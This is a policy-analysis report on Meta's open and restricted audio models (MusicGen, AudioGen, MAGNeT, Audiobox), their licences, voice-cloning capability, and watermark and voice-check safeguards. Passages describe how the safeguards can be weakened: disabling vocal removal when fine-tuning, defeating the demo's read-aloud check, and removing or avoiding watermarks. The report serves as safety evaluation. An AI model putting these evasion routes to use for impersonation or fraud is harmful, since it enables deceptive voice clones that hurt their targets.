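Critics of the "open source" label have the stronger argument, because it fits AudioCraft's code but not its weights. Using one label for both has misled people. As late as March 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *MusicGen* (2026) entry gave the model's licence as MIT, which contradicts Meta's model card, and listed only demo code, although Meta had published the training code.

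However, the dispute has little to do with preventing harm. A non-commercial licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but an anonymous fraudster can ignore it. Vokra, an outside distributor, has tried to enforce the terms in software. Its repackaged copy of AudioGen, *audiogen medium*, won't load in Vokra's program unless the user sets a research flag, but users decide for themselves whether to set it.

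### What others can train

Meta's *MusicGen* training guide explains how to train a model from scratch or continue training one of Meta's. Users supply their own recordings and descriptions, and the code doesn't require the recordings to be instrumental. So although FAIR removed vocals from its own training data, others can continue training its published models on recordings that include them.

A developer called sakemin made this easier with *musicgen-fine-tuner*, which offers the training as an online service. Users upload recordings, and the program removes the vocals unless they turn that setting off. The option to turn it off is meant to save time when the recordings are already instrumental, but someone could also use it to keep a singer's voice in the data. With the default settings, a run takes about 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, which together cost $0.0112 per second,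 or roughly $10 for the run. A run that short may not teach an instrumental model to sing convincingly, let alone in a particular person's voice. Someone with more recordings and computing power could train for longer.

Musicians have also adapted the released models for everyday purposes. *MusicGen Songstarter*, by nateraw, trains MusicGen further on melody loops from a personal sample library to give music producers ideas for songs.

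EnCodec is the part of AudioCraft most useful for voice cloning. It compresses any kind of audio, including speech, and removing vocals from MusicGen's training data doesn't limit it. Microsoft had already built VALL-E on an earlier version. *SSR-Speech* (2024), from another group, also uses EnCodec tokens. Its model edits speech and clones voices by filling gaps in a recording, as Voicebox does. EnCodec can't clone a voice by itself, but developers who use it don't have to build their own codec.

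### Musicians and the music left out

Copet and colleagues acknowledged that generative models could be "an unfair competition for artists, which is an open problem". They responded that open research gives everyone equal access, and that better controls could make the models useful to amateurs and professionals. This may help musicians who want to use MusicGen, but it doesn't help those who lose work because clients use it instead.

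In its announcement, Meta gave the examples of a game developer creating sound effects "on a shoestring budget" and a small business adding a soundtrack to an Instagram post. Either might otherwise pay for stock music or hire someone. Both uses also sound commercial, and the weights' licence forbids commercial use. Licensing the training data was fairer than taking it without permission, but Meta's agreements were with the rights holders, who are not always the people who wrote or played the music.

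MusicGen can also reproduce music from its training data. FAIR gave it the openings of 20,000 training tracks and compared the next five seconds it generated with the originals, using only the first, coarsest stream of tokens. FAIR counted both exact copies and continuations that shared at least 80% of their tokens with the original. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that MusicGen memorised some music exactly and some in part. The test makes copying more likely because it starts the model on a real track and always picks the most likely token. It therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary text description leads to a copy.

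The models also generate some kinds of music better than others. Western styles, especially electronic dance music, dominate the training data, and the descriptions are all in English. FAIR tried training the model on rarer genres more often, but this frequently made it worse overall. Meta hoped that outsiders would use the code to train models on more varied music.

### Later models and standing in 2026

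FAIR kept adding to AudioCraft under similar terms. It released stereo versions of MusicGen and code for training watermarking models, which hide a detectable signal in audio. It also released MAGNeT, trained between November 2023 and January 2024, which fills in many masked tokens at once instead of generating them in order. According to Meta's *MAGNeT Model Card*, FAIR trained the music versions on 16,000 hours of music and again removed vocals. The music versions scored Fréchet distances of 4.2 to 4.6 on MusicCaps, where lower is better, and beat the public MusicGen. The best sound-effects version scored 2.32, worse than AudioGen's 1.77.

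JASCO followed in January 2025, with weights licensed for non-commercial use and public training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *JASCO* (2026) entry. Like Voicebox, it uses flow matching, and it lets users specify chords, drums and a melody as well as a text description.

Many people have tried AudioCraft. Its GitHub repository had about 21,000 stars by November 2024, and getstack.dev's undated page *facebookresearch / audiocraft* lists 22,300. In August 2026 the melody version of MusicGen still had 20,955 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. We can't tell from these figures what people made. The incident list that Hutiri and colleagues compiled covers speech generators, so it is a poor guide to misuse of AudioCraft.

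The release has helped people who study generated music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tests how well AI systems recognise synthetic music, and three of its ten generators are MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO. Its researchers could run the original models, whereas Huang and colleagues had to rebuild Voicebox. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) uses MusicGen as its worked example.

MusicGen, which FAIR released in 2023, has fallen behind as a product. In the *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) rankings, its medium version placed between 14th and 18th, while proprietary systems such as Suno took most of the top places. Newer open models, including ACE-Step and Magenta RealTime, were also competitive, so people looking for a free music generator in 2026 have better choices than MusicGen.

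## Audiobox: a public demo, selected researchers and a watermark

On 30 November 2023, five and a half months after withholding Voicebox, Meta announced Audiobox, a successor that imitated voices more closely. It followed with a public interactive demo and a research paper on 11 December, but FAIR still did not release the weights to the public. To limit misuse, FAIR relied on a voice check in the demo and an inaudible watermark.

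### One model for speech and sound effects

Voicebox needed a recording to imitate, and it copied the mood and room noise along with the voice. AudioGen worked from descriptions but produced mumbling instead of words. *Audiobox* (Vyas, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. A user can describe a voice or a sound effect, supply a recording of a voice, or do both. When a user does both, the recording sets the voice and the description sets everything else, so the same person can seem to speak sadly or in a cathedral.

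FAIR trained the model in stages, beginning with gap-filling on 160,000 hours of speech, 20,000 hours of music and 6,000 hours of sound effects. This stage needed no transcripts or descriptions, which are scarce. The model uses flow matching, as Voicebox does, but generates EnCodec's internal numbers instead of spectrograms, because Voicebox's type of vocoder handles music and sound effects poorly.

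FAIR then trained the model on 100,000 hours of transcribed speech and on sound effects with descriptions. Few detailed descriptions of voices existed, so FAIR produced its own. It collected labels for each speaker's age, pitch, accent and emotion, some of them from software, and used the language model Llama 2 to turn the labels into sentences in many styles, including "This young bloke's ticked off". People also wrote descriptions for 500 hours of speech.

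FAIR taught the model to separate a voice from its mood by giving it a second recording of the same speaker that differed in emotion, speed or surroundings. For example, if the model had to produce an angry shout outdoors, the voice sample might be a calm sentence spoken indoors. Copying the sample's mood would give the wrong result, so the model learned to take only the voice from it.

The model also had to work with any combination of inputs, so FAIR left some out at random. It omitted the voice sample from half the examples and the description from 30%. In 70% of the examples with a voice sample, it hid all the surrounding audio. As a result, 24.5% of examples (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) had a voice sample and a description but no surrounding audio.

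### How closely Audiobox copies a voice

FAIR's headline result was a similarity score of 0.745 on the audiobook test that VALL-E and Voicebox had used. Voicebox scored 0.696 in the same comparison. The 0.745 belongs to Audiobox Speech, a version that generates only speech, and it uses voice samples that the model's own codec had processed. Comparing the output with the original recordings is fairer:

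| | Similarity: audiobooks | Similarity: conversations | Similarity: average of five collections | Word error rate: average | Listeners: likeness, audiobooks (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | 0.674 | 0.452 | 0.531 | 6.1% | 2.85 |
| Audiobox Speech | 0.734 | 0.608 | 0.642 | 4.0% | 3.88 |
| Audiobox (speech and sound effects) | 0.732 | 0.610 | 0.656 | 4.8% | 3.72 |

Audiobox improved on Voicebox most for speech other than audiobooks, which were the only kind of speech in Voicebox's training data. Meta said Audiobox beat Voicebox by more than 30% on "a variety of speech styles". By the automatic score, the combined model gained more than 30% on three of the five collections, and its average gain was 24%.

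Changing the mood while keeping the voice gave less consistent results. On a collection of expressive speech, similarity was 0.181 with only a description and 0.377 with a voice sample as well. Real recordings of the same speaker in different moods scored 0.395, so the imitation was about as close as the test could show. However, the word error rate rose from 4.5% to 7.7%. On accented speech with added noise and echo, the model scored 0.344, compared with 0.526 for real recordings.

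For sound effects, the combined model's Fréchet audio distance was 1.10, and a version that generated only sound effects reached 0.77. TANGO, the best of the earlier models in that comparison, scored 1.57. To get the Audiobox scores, FAIR generated 16 or 32 clips for each description and kept the one that a scoring network rated the best match. Without this selection, the sound-effects version scored 0.91, still better than TANGO's result.

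Vyas and colleagues also tested voices with 64 accents and concluded that the model showed no significant bias. They accepted differences in similarity of up to one standard deviation, a loose standard that a group could have passed even if the model copied its voices noticeably worse.

Control over mood also makes a voice cloner more useful to a fraudster. The Newfoundland callers posed as grandchildren who had been in an accident. To do this with Voicebox, a fraudster would have needed a recording of the grandchild sounding upset, but Audiobox could use a calm recording and a description of the mood. Vyas and colleagues were more specific about the risks than the Voicebox paper, naming "misinformation and impersonation."

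### Who could use it

Meta released Audiobox under a research-only licence to what it called "hand-selected" researchers and institutions with a track record in speech research. It said it wanted a diverse set of partners to work on responsible AI. When a reporter asked why Audiobox wasn't open source, Meta repeated this explanation.

Researchers could also apply for access through Meta's *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant*, which offered the models, related code and up to $50,000, with a deadline of 9 February 2024. Maginative's *Meta Launches Audiobox Demo Website and Announces Grant Program* reported an earlier deadline of 2 February and a plan for up to ten grants. Meta's *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024) limited applications to people at non-profit organisations, academic institutions and research institutes.

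Meta awarded at least one grant. SUTD's *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant* (2024) announced in April that Meta had selected Soujanya Poria, an assistant professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and his team. The university said recipients would get access to "closed-source models". This was more access than FAIR had offered with Voicebox, but Meta decided who could examine Audiobox and for what purpose.

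The demo was open to far more people. Users could clone their own voice, invent one from a description, restyle a recording, remove noise or generate sound effects. Another page let them combine several voices and effects into a story. VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds* called the clone of the reporter's voice "eerily similar, though not exactly the same."

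The demo's terms prohibited commercial use and excluded people in Illinois and Texas. VentureBeat attributed the exclusion to those states' laws on collecting voice recordings. The exclusion lowered Meta's legal risk from recording users, but it offered little protection against impersonation, since a clip made in another state could reach anyone.

### The voice check

To add a voice to the demo, users had to read a prompt aloud. The prompt changed at short, regular intervals, and Maginative reported that users had 50 seconds to read it. The changing prompt made it hard to use an existing recording of someone else, because that person was very unlikely to have said the same words. Meta compared the check to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

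ElevenLabs' early service needed only a clean recording of about a minute, and its users cloned celebrities' voices without their involvement. Audiobox's check would have made that much harder. It was less suited to stopping a skilled mimic or someone who used another cloning program to produce the prompt. Meta said the check made impersonation with recorded audio "extremely difficult" but gave no figures in its announcement. The check was also part of the demo, so it did not restrict researchers who had the model itself.

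### How the watermark works

FAIR took Audiobox's watermark from Seamless, Meta's speech-translation project. The system adds a faint signal to the generated audio, and a detector estimates the probability that each short frame contains the signal. The system is trained to change the sound as little as possible and to label each frame correctly.

For the second aim, the penalty is −ln(p) on a frame with the watermark and −ln(1 − p) on a frame without it. If the detector gives a watermarked frame a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11, but at 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training reduces the average penalty, so confident mistakes have the largest effect.

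Because the detector judges each frame separately, it can identify which words in a partly edited recording were generated. The Voicebox classifier was weak on such recordings. The detector also detects a signal that Meta added on purpose, rather than traces left by a vocoder.

Vyas and colleagues tested the watermark on speech and sound effects from most of Audiobox's tasks. They applied eleven kinds of edit: three frequency filters, two kinds of noise, making the audio louder or quieter, echo, slowing, smoothing and resampling. The detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unmarked audio. It missed at most 0.3% of watermarked audio and did worst on slowed clips.

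Even so, many flags could be wrong if watermarked clips are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million genuine clips and 1,000 watermarked ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag 1,000 genuine clips. If it also flagged every watermarked clip, half of its flags would be wrong. With a million clips of each kind, only about one flag in a thousand would be wrong. A platform that checks mostly genuine audio would therefore need a stricter threshold or a second check before acting on a flag.

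### How the watermark held up in later tests

Meta said it had tested the watermark against "a broad range of attacks" and found it more robust than the best existing methods. The published test supports a narrower claim, because the eleven edits are ordinary changes rather than deliberate attempts to defeat the detector. None of them is compression, which most audio undergoes when people share it online. The results also do not compare the watermark with any other. Meta may have run further tests, but Vyas and colleagues did not report them.

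Most later evidence comes from AudioSeal, a watermark that FAIR released in June 2024. Meta (2024) wrote that Audiobox used a "similar" watermark, so tests of AudioSeal are useful but indirect evidence about it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that AudioSeal was the only watermark Meta had named for audio in its public products. It also had to rely on indirect evidence, using clips from AudioGen as a stand-in for those products' output.

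AudioSeal's developers included compression in their own tests. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives an average AUC of 0.97 across the edits they tested. This means the detector would score a random watermarked clip above a random unmarked one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

AudioSeal also led the audio section of an independent comparison from October 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, with a combined score of 0.98. It was the fastest of the methods that met the benchmark's requirements, taking 4.9 milliseconds of graphics-processor time per second of audio, or about 18 seconds for an hour-long recording. The audio test used only 46 source clips, six of them music.

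Other researchers found changes that defeat watermarks. In tests for *LambdaMark* (2026), AudioSeal's detector did little better than guessing after certain simple changes. In one case it found 4% of the watermarked clips, although it didn't flag any unmarked ones. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reported that many existing watermarks became much less reliable under a class of changes that the Audiobox test didn't include.

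Both papers propose rival watermarks, so their developers had a reason to choose tests that existing methods would fail. That incentive matters less here than it would in a ranking, because a forger needs only one change that defeats the watermark. Making a watermark harder to remove can also mean altering the sound more. The second paper's watermark scored 3.03 on PESQ, a speech-quality measure where higher is better, while AudioSeal scored 4.37.

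Meta's own engineers had trouble with compression when they worked on watermarks for short videos, which platforms may compress more than once. With one setting, their detector was little better than guessing after two rounds of compression. When they limited the watermark to lower frequencies, the detector was right 90.5% of the time. Their results suggest that the compression test was a serious omission, though engineers can reduce the effect of compression if they know how a platform handles its audio.

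### Audio without a watermark

A watermark can identify only audio from systems that add one. If the detector finds nothing, the clip may be genuine or come from another generator, or someone may have removed the watermark. Forgers can use F5-TTS or other open voice-cloning models instead of Meta's tools, and people who run such a model themselves can leave out any watermarking step.

Watermarks are easiest to enforce in a hosted service such as the Audiobox demo, because users don't control the program that adds them. The watermarks help a platform label clips from ordinary users and trace careless misuse, but a determined fraudster would have good reason to use a different generator.

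### AudioSeal and the end of the demo

AudioSeal was meant to protect people from misuse of FAIR's audio models, and its licence was less restrictive than theirs. Companies could use it commercially, whereas Audiobox was for research only and MusicGen's weights had a non-commercial licence. The looser terms make sense because a watermark becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. Meta said that AudioSeal's detection was up to 485 times faster than earlier methods, which matters to a platform that checks large numbers of clips. But a public detector also lets forgers test whether they have removed the watermark.

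On the same day, FAIR released versions of Chameleon, a family of models that can take in and produce both text and images. The public versions could produce only text and were licensed only for research. Meta withheld the image generator "at this time", the same phrase it had used for Voicebox, and acknowledged that risks remained even in the versions it released. As it had with MusicGen's vocals, FAIR limited what the public models could do before releasing the weights.

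Meta later put voice generation into its products. Meta's help page describes an experimental voice mode in the Meta AI app that adds pauses and filler words to imitate natural conversation. According to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company, a translation feature for Reels, Meta's short videos, dubs speakers into other languages while keeping the sound of their voices, and Meta bought the voice company PlayAI in July 2025.

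Meta added a note to its Audiobox announcement saying that the demo was no longer available as of February 2026, but gave no reason. Closing the demo ended public access to the model, which Meta can no longer do with MusicGen.

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed the lawsuit on 12 May 2026. They allege that Meta trained Voicebox, Audiobox and other models on their recordings without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires before a company collects a voiceprint. They also allege that Meta excludes Illinois and Texas from the Reels translation feature, the same two states it excluded from the Audiobox demo. They want damages and a court order making Meta destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed recordings.

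The court would first have to establish whose recordings Meta used. Meta told VentureBeat in 2023 that it had trained Audiobox on "publicly available and licensed datasets" but didn't name them. The plaintiffs say this secrecy prevents them from knowing how much Illinois speech the data contains. The plaintiffs' account of the technology is also wrong in places. Loevy & Loevy describe Voicebox as working on EnCodec tokens, but it works on spectrograms. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported on 4 August that Meta had asked the court to dismiss the case.
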